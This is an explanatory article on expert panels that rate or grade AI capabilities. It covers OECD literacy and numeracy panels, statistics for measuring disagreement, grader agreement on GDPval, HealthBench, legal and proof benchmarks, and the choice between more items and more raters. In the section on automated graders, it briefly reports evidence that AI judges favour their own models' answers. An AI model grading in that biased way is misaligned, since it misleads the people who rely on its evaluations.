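# Expert Panels on AI Capabilities: How Much Experts Disagree, and How the Size and Make-up of a Panel Change Its Results

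## Why experts are asked what AI can do, and what a panel produces

An expert panel on AI capabilities is a group of people with relevant knowledge who each answer the same questions about what artificial intelligence can do. An organiser then combines their answers into one result. Governments use these panels to plan schooling and employment policy, and researchers use them to estimate AI abilities that nobody has built a test for. Panel members usually get the same instructions as well, but they often disagree.

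A study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives an idea of how far experts disagree. In December 2021 the OECD showed 11 computer scientists the 56 questions of a numeracy test for adults and asked how confident they were that AI at the time could answer each one. One question involved using a salesperson's mileage log to work out the expenses due on the last trip, which were the miles times a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily sum. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), five of the 11 gave low ratings on almost every question, while four gave mostly high ones. The OECD later brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI. In the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, the average ratings of the 15 experts cover the whole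 scale, with five people between 0% and 20% and four between 80% and 100%.

A ministry would have concluded that AI could do almost none of the test if it had happened to consult only the five, and nearly all of it if it had consulted only the four.

### Three jobs for an expert

The numeracy panel gave capability ratings, which are experts' judgements of whether, or how surely, current AI could do a task. The experts see the task but no AI output. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, they had to imagine a research team with one year and one million US dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test. The experts then marked 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know", where 0% meant a confident No and 100% a confident Yes.

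A working system that solves the task proves a "No" rating wrong, but one that fails doesn't disprove a "Yes", because a different system, or the same one after a year of adaptation, might have succeeded. The system also has to date from the time of the rating, because newer systems can do much better. On one set of school science questions, GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved 66%, and its successor GPT-4 solved 84% only months later, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. The OECD came close to a fair check in 2023, when researchers compared GPT-3.5's answers to 16 science questions with ratings that experts had given in 2022, after the model's release. GPT-3.5 had solved 12 of the 16.

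Grading differs from capability rating because the expert judges work that an AI system has produced. One of the tasks that the OECD put to experts in 2022 was to review and summarise a set of e-mails as an administrative assistant would. An expert gives a capability rating by saying whether AI could do this task, and grades by reading a summary that a language model has written and saying whether an office could use it.

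A grade is given to work that has actually been done, but it can still be harder to prove wrong than a rating. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, which leaves the grader little to decide, but a summary has none. A colleague may be able to show that the grader missed a false statement. Beyond plain errors like that, the only evidence is what other competent graders think and what happens when somebody acts on the summary. Agreement among graders is the weaker evidence, because they may all be too easily impressed by fluent prose.

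A forecast is an expert's probability or estimate for what AI will do by a future date. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that its experts, who made forecasts as well as ratings, expected AI to solve the entire adult literacy and numeracy tests by 2026. Anyone can check such a forecast once the date arrives, provided that the wording defines what counts as solving the test and under what conditions. Checking probabilities takes many forecasts, because an expert who gives an event a 70% chance has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen. Across those forecasts, events given a 70% chance should happen roughly seven times in ten.

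Forecasts about AI can rarely be checked against outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and it is too early to score either date.

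Experts' ratings of current AI can include forecasts. The OECD asked the four mathematics specialists about current AI but allowed for a one-year project. Some of them rated AI highly because they thought research was moving so fast that such a project would succeed. The specialist who gave the lowest rating considered only what existing techniques could do, but agreed that AI would probably succeed within the year.

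### Why ask people when benchmarks exist

Computer scientists have a more direct way to find out what AI can do than asking experts. They run a system on one of hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and publish the result. In *Overview*, the opening chapter of the OECD's 2023 volume, Staneva calls such results direct measures and expert surveys indirect ones, and acknowledges that the direct measures are more objective.

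Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD came to rely on experts, point out that benchmarks often measure performance on narrow tasks, that nobody had grouped the results into broad areas meaningful to policymakers, and that some skills important for people are not covered at all. Many benchmarks also allow no comparison with human performance. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. An official cannot tell from that score which school subjects or occupations are affected. Sarma and colleagues add that systems often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, which makes it poorly suited to measuring a trend over a decade.

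For some abilities, there are few tests to run. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* names social interaction and creativity as areas without formal assessments, in contrast to language and vision, where researchers have built benchmarks for decades. Experts can still reason from related evidence. Somebody who knows how well robots grasp objects and cope with cluttered rooms has grounds for an opinion on whether a robot could move a paralysed patient, another task the OECD used in 2022.

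This defence of panels is weaker if experts' opinions mostly summarise published scores, because asking for them may then add the experts' own errors and very little information. Baret and colleagues report that the experts continually referred to benchmark results while making their ratings, and no single person can follow the thousands of measures that researchers publish. The OECD accepted this criticism. After the 2022 studies it turned towards direct measures and kept experts to choose among them, interpret them and fill the gaps between them.

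That division of labour seems right, and the balance has since shifted further towards testing. In 2021 a panel could argue at length over whether some system might manage the mileage log, but today anyone can give a chatbot the question and look at the answer. Panels are most useful when the question is broad, no test exists, or the answer lies in the future.

### The OECD project and the tests it borrowed

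The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project began in 2019, after a pilot study in 2016. Staneva describes its purpose as giving policymakers a small set of regular measures that compare AI with human skills and that they can read like figures for economic growth, inflation or unemployment. The 2021 and 2022 studies tried out different tests, groups of experts and instructions.

| Date | What the experts judged | Who judged |
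|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Adult tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers | 11 computer scientists, at a two-day meeting |
| December 2021 | Adult literacy and numeracy tests | 11 computer scientists, six of them from the pilot, in an online survey and a four-hour meeting |
| June 2022 | School science questions | 12 experts who already knew the project, then 33 new ones who answered online without meeting |
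| July 2022 | 13 practical tasks from occupational examinations | 12 experts |
| September 2022 | Adult numeracy test, with revised instructions | Four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI |

In September 2022 the OECD also asked experts about the 13 occupational tasks again, this time about the separate capabilities each task requires. All of these studies came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their ratings are of little use for judging current AI. They are useful as a record of how experts judge, and in some cases the same people rated the same test years apart. The project has since moved on to nine scales of AI capability, which the OECD published in a trial version in June 2025, and OECD (2026) maps those scales to occupations.

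Most of the evidence on disagreement comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after the programme that runs it, which tests how well people aged 16 to 65 handle everyday reading and arithmetic. About 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies took part in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The literacy test has 57 questions, built around texts such as job postings, web pages and newspaper articles. In one, test-takers read a short article with two bar charts and pick out two countries whose values fall within a given range. The 56 numeracy questions use price lists, maps, tables and pictures as well as text. Each question is an *item*, which means a single task or question that every expert on a panel judges.

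PIAAC's designers sort the items by how many people get them right. There are six levels, from below Level 1 up to Level 5, and a person in the middle of a level can answer about 67% of the items at that level. In literacy, an adult in the middle of Level 2 gets 92% of the Level 1 items and only 26% of those at Level 3. The OECD merged the levels at both ends for its analysis, which gives this distribution:

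| Difficulty | Literacy items | Numeracy items |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 9 |
| Level 2 | 15 | 21 |
| Level 3 | 23 | 20 |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 6 |

The highest level has only six numeracy items, so changing the verdict on one of them moves that level's result by about 17 percentage points.

If a panel judges what share of the items at each level of a human test AI can solve, the OECD can compare those shares with the shares that adults achieve. However, the levels are based on what humans find difficult, which can differ from what AI finds difficult. One item asks for a count of packaged bottles in a picture, which hardly any adult finds difficult. The experts in the pilot study gave AI their lowest rating on this item because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the image recognition of the time. The rating reflected a weakness in AI's vision and did not measure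 its arithmetic. In the later study, too, the majority of the 15 experts expected AI to solve 67% of the easiest numeracy items and 75% of those one level up, whereas any human group would do better on the easiest items.

The second test comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD has run since 2000 to compare 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The project used 20 science items the OECD had already released. Students have to explain phenomena or draw conclusions from evidence, on topics such as nutrition, disease control and climate change. The items span six levels, from recalling simple facts to using conceptual models. Some are multiple-choice and others require a written answer. Most consist of text, with an occasional image or table, so the set is more uniform than the numeracy test, and experts found it easier to agree on.

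### What comes out of a panel

The experts' answers form a grid of numbers, with a row for each expert and a column for each item. Policymakers usually want an *aggregate* instead, a single figure that the organiser makes from all the answers, such as an average or a majority verdict. For the numeracy test of 2021 and 2022, the headline aggregate was that AI could solve around two-thirds of the items.

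A reader can't tell from that figure alone that nine of the 15 experts gave answers near one end of the scale or the other. The reader also needs the *spread*, which is how far apart the experts' answers are. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average, or as an interquartile range, the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers.

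Experts make two kinds of error, and averaging reduces only one of them. Suppose AI can solve 60 of the 100 items on a test, and five experts estimate 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Their average is exactly 60 because the high and low guesses cancel out. This is *scatter*. A panel of only the first two experts would have averaged 45, so adding members helps, and the number needed can be calculated. Now suppose all five experts overlooked the same recent method, so that each estimate is 20 lower and the average falls to 40. This is *shared error*, a mistake that most of the panel makes in the same direction. Adding a hundred experts with the same gap in their knowledge would only make the average more likely to be close to 40.

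The lowest and highest guesses are 40 points apart in both cases, so the organiser cannot detect the shared error from how much the experts disagree. Close agreement would not rule out such an error either.

Baret and colleagues suggest how such an error could arise in a panel on AI. Specialists in language processing may not know of every advance in computer vision, so they may rate AI too low on items that contain pictures. If they make up most of a panel, their ratings on those items will be similarly low, and a lone vision researcher who has seen the newer systems at work will look like the outlier.

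## How far experts differ when they rate the same tasks

The 11 computer scientists who rated both of the OECD's adult tests in December 2021 mostly agreed about literacy but were divided over numeracy. A panel that agrees on one test may therefore disagree on another.

Each answer on the OECD's five-point scale expresses both a verdict and a degree of confidence. Two experts who mark 75% and 100% agree that AI can do the item and differ only in how sure they are, while two who mark 25% and 75% disagree about whether AI can do it. The OECD counts 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes. In its basic count, it leaves out "Maybe" (50%) and "Don't know".

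### Agreement on literacy, two camps on numeracy

Counted this way, the experts' individual averages for literacy ranged from 46% to 100%, so even the most pessimistic expert thought that AI could solve nearly half the test. Among experts who gave a verdict, more than half agreed on 54 of the 57 items, and at least two-thirds agreed on 48. Agreement was weaker on items that people find harder, with a two-thirds majority on all seven of the easiest items but on only seven of the 12 hardest. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 20% of the experts' answers, and only 11 items received neither.

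The numeracy ratings come from all 15 experts, including the four specialists. At least two-thirds of the voting experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 items. On every item, at least one expert was certain that AI could do it and at least one was certain that it couldn't. The boundaries of the two camps, five experts near the bottom of the scale and four near the top, are unclear. The OECD counts four pessimists among the 11 experts in one account of the first round and five in another.

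Experts reached a two-thirds majority on 18 of the 56 numeracy items, only slightly more than chance would produce. If each expert who gave a verdict had tossed a coin instead, there would still have been such majorities on about 15 items. On the literacy test, coin tosses would have produced a little over 20, far fewer than the 48 that the OECD found.

The numeracy experts were not guessing, however. If they had tossed a coin for each of the 56 items, their averages would have been near 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation among the first 11 experts was 35.1 points. Most of the experts in the two camps repeated the same verdict from one item to the next, and the votes looked random only because the camps were similar in size.

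The experts disagreed more about numeracy than about literacy, but they expressed less uncertainty. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 12% of the numeracy answers, compared with 20% for literacy. The 2016 pilot had shown the reverse pattern. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reports that about half of the numeracy items in the pilot drew three or more uncertain answers, compared with 18% in the follow-up, even though more people answered in the follow-up. The average majority, or the share of voting experts on the larger side of an item, fell from 74% to 62%, close to the average of about 61% expected if the experts had voted by coin toss.

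The OECD offers two explanations. One is that in 2016 researchers had hardly applied language models to mathematics, so the experts had little evidence and were unsure in much the same way. By 2021 there were many more results, and an expert could find support for a firm opinion in either direction. The other is that the experts had different kinds of AI system in mind.

The second explanation fits the ratings of the people who took part in both years. Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing, gave ratings for numeracy that averaged 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021. He attributed the drop to assuming a more general system the second time, and an expert who has settled on such a demanding reading of the question can be quite certain that the answer is No. Kenneth Forbus, who works on analogical and spatial reasoning, went from 51% to 98% on the same test, so the gap between the two men grew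 from 19 points to 96.

An organiser therefore can't find the disputed items by looking for the ones that experts say they are unsure about. When the OECD dropped the ten numeracy items with three or more uncertain answers, the results barely changed. None of the 11 experts changed their answers after the discussion at the 2021 meeting, although each had seen their own ratings next to the group's average beforehand and could reopen the survey afterwards.

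### How the same ratings can look agreed or disputed

Organisers can measure agreement in several ways, and the choice can reverse the result. The simplest is a *majority threshold*, the share of voting experts who must take the same side before an item counts as agreed. The standard deviation uses squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme answers can raise it a lot. The interquartile range leaves out the extremes. With nine answers ranked from lowest to highest, it is the distance from the third to the seventh.

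The following table applies all three to invented answers from nine experts.

| Answers | Yes–No votes, "Maybe" omitted | Two-thirds majority | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1: four at 25%, five at 75% | 5–4 | No | 26 | 50 |
| Item 2: two at 0%, seven at 100% | 7–2 | Yes | 44 | 0 |
| Item 3: six at 50%, three at 75% | 3–0 | Yes | 13 | 25 |

Item 2 has the largest standard deviation of the three, because two experts' ratings are 100 points away from everyone else's. Its interquartile range is zero, which would indicate perfect agreement. Item 1 fails the two-thirds rule even though none of the experts who rated it is certain. Item 3 passes unanimously, but only three of the nine experts voted on it.

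These measures are all valid, but each discards information that a reader might need. With panels of 10 or 15 people, the organiser can print how many experts gave each answer. This takes one line per item, and readers can then apply whatever threshold suits their decision.

The number of items on which the OECD finds agreement depends heavily on the rule it uses. One version gives less weight to cautious answers, counting 75% as three-quarters of a Yes and 25% as three-quarters of a No. If seven experts mark 75% and two mark 25%, Yes has seven of the nine votes but a weight of only 5.25 out of nine, or 58%, which is less than two-thirds. In another version, "Maybe" counts as half a Yes.

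| Counting rule | Literacy: simple majority (of 57 items) | Literacy: two-thirds | Numeracy: simple majority (of 56 items) | Numeracy: two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No, "Maybe" omitted | 54 | 48 | 53 | 18 |
| Weighted by confidence, "Maybe" omitted | 53 | 30 | 42 | 3 |
| Weighted, "Maybe" as half a Yes | 54 | 42 | 48 | 8 |

How united the numeracy panel looks depends on the rule used to define agreement. It reached a majority on 53 of the 56 items, but a confident two-thirds majority on only three. Agreement looks higher for literacy than for numeracy under every rule, so that comparison is more reliable than any single number in the table.

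Statisticians also have measures that allow for luck. The best known is *Cohen's kappa*, for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two experts give the same verdict on 84 of 100 items. If each says Yes to half the items, chance alone would make them agree on 50, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.68. If each says Yes to 90 items, chance would make them agree on 82, and kappa is only 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. A low kappa can therefore mean that the experts contradict each other or that nearly every item has the same answer, and a reader also needs the raw agreement to tell which.

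*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of raters, to scales with more than two steps and to data with missing ratings. It compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement expected if ratings were paired at random across the whole study. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) used it on ratings from 52 AI researchers and practitioners, who rated from 1 to 5 how far current AI could automate 844 work tasks done on computers. At least two experts rated each task.

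Alpha was 0.539, so disagreement about a given task was 46% of what randomly paired ratings would produce. By a common convention, alpha must be at least 0.8 to count as reliable and at least 0.667 to support even tentative conclusions. This result meets neither threshold, although Shao and colleagues had added reviews to keep the standard deviation on each task at 1 or below. Alpha was slightly lower, at 0.511, when the same experts judged how much human involvement each task needs.

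For ratings on a numerical scale, many researchers instead report an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or measurement error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of how experts grade AI's answers on mental health, reports a value of 0.269 for a single rater. About 27% of the variation therefore came from differences between the answers, and 73% came from the raters and measurement error.

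### What the spread of averages leaves out

To compare its studies with one another, the OECD averages each expert's ratings over the whole test and then uses the standard deviation to measure how far apart those averages are.

| Study | Number of experts | Standard deviation of their averages |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy, 2016 | 11 | 22.3 |
| Numeracy, December 2021 | 11 | 35.1 |
| Numeracy, September 2022 | 4 | 24.0 |
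| Literacy, 2016 and 2021, and science, 2022 | 11 to 33 | 14.5 to 17.3 |

If 11 experts had averages spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, the standard deviation would be about 33 percentage points. The experts' averages in the 2021 numeracy panel were more spread out than that because so many were near the ends of the scale.

The September 2022 figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from only four people. A standard deviation of 24.0 in a sample that small could easily come from a population of experts whose true standard deviation was 15 or 35, so it is weak evidence that the specialists agreed more than the first 11 experts had.

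The standard deviation of experts' average ratings measures only how much they differ in overall optimism. If one expert says Yes to the first five items of a ten-item test and No to the rest, and a second expert does the opposite, both average 50% and the standard deviation is zero, though they disagree on every item. The statistic can also overstate disagreement. If one expert rates every item 50 points higher than another does, their averages are far apart, but they agree completely about which items are harder for AI. A ministry that only wants to know which tasks AI will take over first could use either expert's ratings.

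The OECD's study of occupational tasks shows that this can happen with a real panel. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* how 12 experts rated 13 tasks in July 2022. The tasks came from German and American examinations for six occupations, including dental assistant, cosmetologist and metalworker. The experts' averages ran from 30% to 73%, and ten of the 12 were between 40% and 60%. The standard deviation of these averages must be between about 9 and 13 percentage points, which is lower than for any of the education tests, so by that measure alone this panel agreed more closely than any other OECD panel.

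The experts' averages were close together, but on four of the 13 tasks, neither Yes nor No received a majority of the 12 votes. The averages were close because the tasks were so varied. The panel's mean confidence ranged from 10% for the task it thought hardest for AI to 92% for the one it thought easiest. An expert who says Yes to some tasks and No to others has an average near the middle, whichever tasks get which answer.

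On each of the other nine tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts agreed. The majority thought AI could do four of these tasks and couldn't do the other five. Kalamova calls this a "full consensus", which is too strong a term for a rule that allows five experts to dissent. If 12 people voted by tossing coins, seven or more would agree on about ten of the 13 tasks. The real experts were less likely to reach seven matching votes by chance, because they could also answer "Maybe" or "Don't know".

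### Where experts disagree most

A panel's average can be close to 0% or 100% only if nearly all the experts agree, so serious disagreements always concern items with averages nearer the middle. An average near 50% can mean that all the experts think AI has a moderate chance of success, or that half are sure it will succeed and half are sure it will fail. The OECD warns of this ambiguity in its numeracy results, where averaging similar numbers of 0% and 100% ratings produces what looks like medium performance.

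Experts are more likely to disagree about some kinds of item, such as those unlike anything that AI researchers usually test. The experts of 2021 found the numeracy items harder to judge than the literacy items, which resembled existing products and benchmarks such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a collection of questions about short texts. Researchers in mathematical AI had worked mainly on proving theorems and solving word problems. Nobody had tried very hard to solve everyday tasks with price lists and logbooks, which had little commercial use, though the experts didn't think these tasks were harder for AI in principle.

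Experts don't always disagree sharply about unfamiliar tasks. Everyday numeracy was no closer to mainstream research in 2016 than it was later, yet the pilot panel's average majority on it was 74%, almost the same as the 75% on literacy. The 2016 experts mostly responded to the lack of evidence by answering "Maybe". Experts split sharply later, when they had enough relevant research to argue from but no system had yet settled the question.

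Items that combine text with charts, maps or pictures also divide experts. Even on the literacy test, the panel split evenly over several items with graphs. All the experts thought that charts were still difficult for AI, but some believed that a team could overcome this by training a system on enough similar charts. The numeracy test contains many more such items, including some that people find very easy. Experts reached a two-thirds majority on only two of its nine easiest items, compared with all seven of the easiest literacy items. They were also most uncertain about those easy numeracy items, where 17% of answers were uncertain, compared with 8% on the hardest. An organiser therefore can't assume that experts will agree about tasks that people find easy.

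The evidence on physical work is less clear. Of the four disputed occupational tasks, two were manual (a metalworking job and a manicure), one was building a three-dimensional model with design software, and one was office work. The experts were closer to agreement on more delicate manual work. Their average confidence that a machine could give a client a chemical wave, which involves winding hair around rods, was only 19%, compared with 35% for the manicure, on which they were divided.

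Some of the disagreement about practical tasks had little to do with AI. Many of the computer scientists didn't know the trades involved, and some searched the internet for explanations of cosmetic, nursing and engineering work before answering. The description of the design task didn't specify which object the candidate had to model, so one expert could picture a cup and another a car. The experts also pointed out that a robot's surroundings matter as much as its movements. A robot that works reliably in a factory, where engineers have fixed the position of every part, may fail at a similar job in somebody's home. Two experts with the same knowledge of robots could therefore give opposite ratings if the description didn't specify the setting.

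## How far experts differ when they grade work that AI has produced

The OECD's experts disagreed partly because they had to imagine the AI system they were rating, and they imagined different ones. Graders can see the actual work they are judging. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this prevents camps like those in the numeracy panel, but two professionals still often judge the same piece of work differently.

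### Office work and medical advice

OpenAI built the GDPval test from real work in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and estate agents. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI's work on 220 of these tasks with the work of an experienced human. The graders came from the same occupation as the task and ranked the pieces without knowing who had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and three people graded each AI output.

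Agreement between the expert graders averaged 70.8%. A verdict scores 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie against a clear preference counts as half agreement.

Patwardhan and colleagues give no figure for chance agreement, which depends on how often the AI wins. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who picked winners at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time (0.39² + 0.61²). For the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5%, they would agree 78% of the time. The researchers found that experts agree most about the weakest models, and they attribute this to poor work being easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the extra agreement would appear even if the graders were guessing at these rates.

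The graders could also sometimes guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok's answers occasionally included the model's name. If most graders dislike AI's style, they will agree with each other more often without judging the work any better.

OpenAI later showed other experts a set of GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human's work. In 23% of their ratings, these experts judged the AI's version better.

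HealthBench, also from OpenAI, tests AI replies to health questions. Physicians decide whether a reply meets a given criterion, such as one on when to refer somebody to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore only about 0.37, despite raw agreement of 77.5%.

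The physicians hardly differed in how lenient they were overall. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that the standard deviation of the physicians' leniency was about 7 percentage points, compared with 35 for the average ratings in the OECD's numeracy panel of December 2021. The physicians' disagreements were about particular cases. They disagreed 28% of the time when a conversation left out facts or was ambiguous, but only 13% of the time when the medicine itself was uncertain, which was no more than on straightforward cases.

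No physician graded the same case twice, so some of these disagreements may come from physicians who would grade a case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Law and mathematics

Legal graders can differ by enough to turn a pass into a fail. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected three blind reviews for each of 45 solutions to German legal cases. People wrote 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI's help, and AI systems wrote the other 15. Five legal experts shared the reviewing and used the same ten-part marking scheme. The highest and lowest of a solution's three marks differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100, where the pass mark is 50.

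Graders also disagree about work written by people. Nagl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and only 42% of the marks came within one point of the average for that exam.

Experts agree more when they look for errors in a mathematical proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, to mark over 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs each went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

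For much of the project, though, the judges also saw an AI-written summary of possible flaws in each proof, which could lead two judges to notice or miss the same things. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing how often the judges agreed with the AI before and after they introduced the summaries, and found no significant change.

Research-level proofs are harder to grade. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a problem's author normally scores AI's attempts from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a full solution). When other mathematicians regraded a sample, 56.2% of 144 pairs of scores matched exactly and 89.6% were within one point, which the paper describes as high agreement. Two people choosing at random among the four scores would be within one point 62.5% of the time. One point is also the difference between major progress and a full solution.

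| Work graded | Graders per item | Who graded | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks | 3 | People in the occupation | 71% | 52% for GPT-5, 78% for GPT-4o |
| Health advice | Usually 2 | Physicians | 77.5% | 65% |
| Competition proofs | 2, for a tenth of the proofs | Olympiad-level mathematicians | 90% | 51% |
| Research proofs | At least 2, for a sample | Research mathematicians | 56% exact | At least 25% |

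High agreement means little when almost all the work gets the same mark. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored the legal language in AI's accounts of court rulings. Their average marks were 4.89 and 4.79 out of 5, and they gave the same mark 89% of the time.

Grading work in smaller pieces helps experts agree on some judgements. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports a test in which two legal experts graded AI's answers point by point. Their agreement about correctness rose by 11%, but they disagreed about as much as before on whether the points were relevant.

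### What limited agreement does to a score

Grading errors push a win rate towards 50%. Suppose that every GDPval comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently gets a share *e* of the comparisons wrong. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Dekoninck and colleagues use this formula to estimate that each of their judges errs on about 5% of proofs. For GDPval's 70.8%, the formula gives an *e* of about 18%. At that error rate, a system whose work was always better than the human's would win only 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win 18%. GPT-5's 39% would correspond to a true rate of about 33%.

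Averaging the verdicts of more graders doesn't remove this distortion, because each new verdict is just as likely to be wrong. Taking the majority verdict of three experts on each output would lower the error rate from 18% to about 8%.

The assumptions can't be quite right, since GPT-4o won only 12.5%, less than the supposed minimum of 18%. Graders must make fewer mistakes when the AI's work is clearly worse. Similarly, the physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on those in between. Experts are therefore least reliable when AI's work is close to the human standard, which is when people most want to know which is better. A win rate of 50% may mean that the two are equally good, or that graders couldn't tell the difference.

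### Automated graders that match experts

Expert grading is slow, so developers often have another AI system do it and report that it agrees with experts almost as often as they agree with each other. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 points below the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. Under the assumptions above, the automated grader would be wrong in about 26% of comparisons and an expert in 18%, a difference of about 8 points. A grader that made no errors would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, so one that reached 71% would still be wrong as often as a single expert.

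Several experts can correct one another's mistakes, whereas an automated grader may repeat the same mistake across all the work it grades. OpenAI's grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed least with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers.

An automated grader may also do well on human work and badly on AI's. Nagl and colleagues tested whether their AI judge could stand in for a human reviewer. It did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but didn't match any of them on solutions written by AI. The samples are small, but all six AI judges in the study did worse on AI's work.

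An overall agreement score can also hide a difference of principle. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI models mark the same 15 answers from a mock exam. The examiners' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.36 overall, but 0.75 on two of the three questions. On the remaining question, they disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

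The official marking rules don't make clear who was right. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 marked at or near the level of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. A developer who picks the AI judge that agrees best with the panel's average will tend to lose the minority's reading of the rules, and the high agreement score won't show this.

### More items or more graders

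An organiser who can pay for 1,000 gradings could have 1,000 outputs graded once or 100 outputs graded ten times. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used a simulation to compare such choices in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). They took real datasets in which several people had labelled the same items, such as online comments that might be toxic. They used the patterns in these data to simulate human labels and the answers of two AI systems, one of which they made worse by a set amount. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest budget at which the difference between the systems was statistically significant.

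The best split depended on the measure used to compare the systems with people. *Accuracy* is how often a system gives the most common human answer. *Total variation* and *KL-divergence* both measure how far a system's mix of answers is from the human mix. *Wins* counts the items on which one system comes closer to the human answers than the other.

| Measure | Toxic comments: labels needed | Raters per comment | Chatbot safety: labels needed | Raters per conversation |
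|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1,000 | 120 | 500 | 80 |
| Wins | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| KL-divergence | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 300 |

Suppose 80% of people would call a certain comment harmless. A single rater would give the majority's answer 80% of the time, and a vote among three raters would give it about 90% of the time. For the same money as the three-rater vote, the organiser could have one rater label that comment and two more. Occasional wrong labels partly cancel out over many comments, and each new comment adds evidence about which system is better.

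A single rater gives only one answer, so they can't show that opinion is split 80 to 20. With ten raters, the observed share would typically miss the true 80% by about 13 percentage points, and with 100 raters by about 4. An organiser who wants to know how well AI reproduces the whole range of opinion therefore needs many raters for each item.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) advise adding items when only the majority's answer matters and using more than ten raters per item when the range of opinion matters. They say about 1,000 labels can be enough if the split between items and raters is right.

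That figure isn't a safe rule. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a similar simulation in which one dataset, of hate speech about Brexit, needed at least 10,000 ratings. The best number of raters also depends on the organiser's aim. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest margin of error instead of the clearest sign of a difference, the best number for total variation fell to between five and seven raters on the toxicity and safety data. They have not tested their recommendations by collecting new data.

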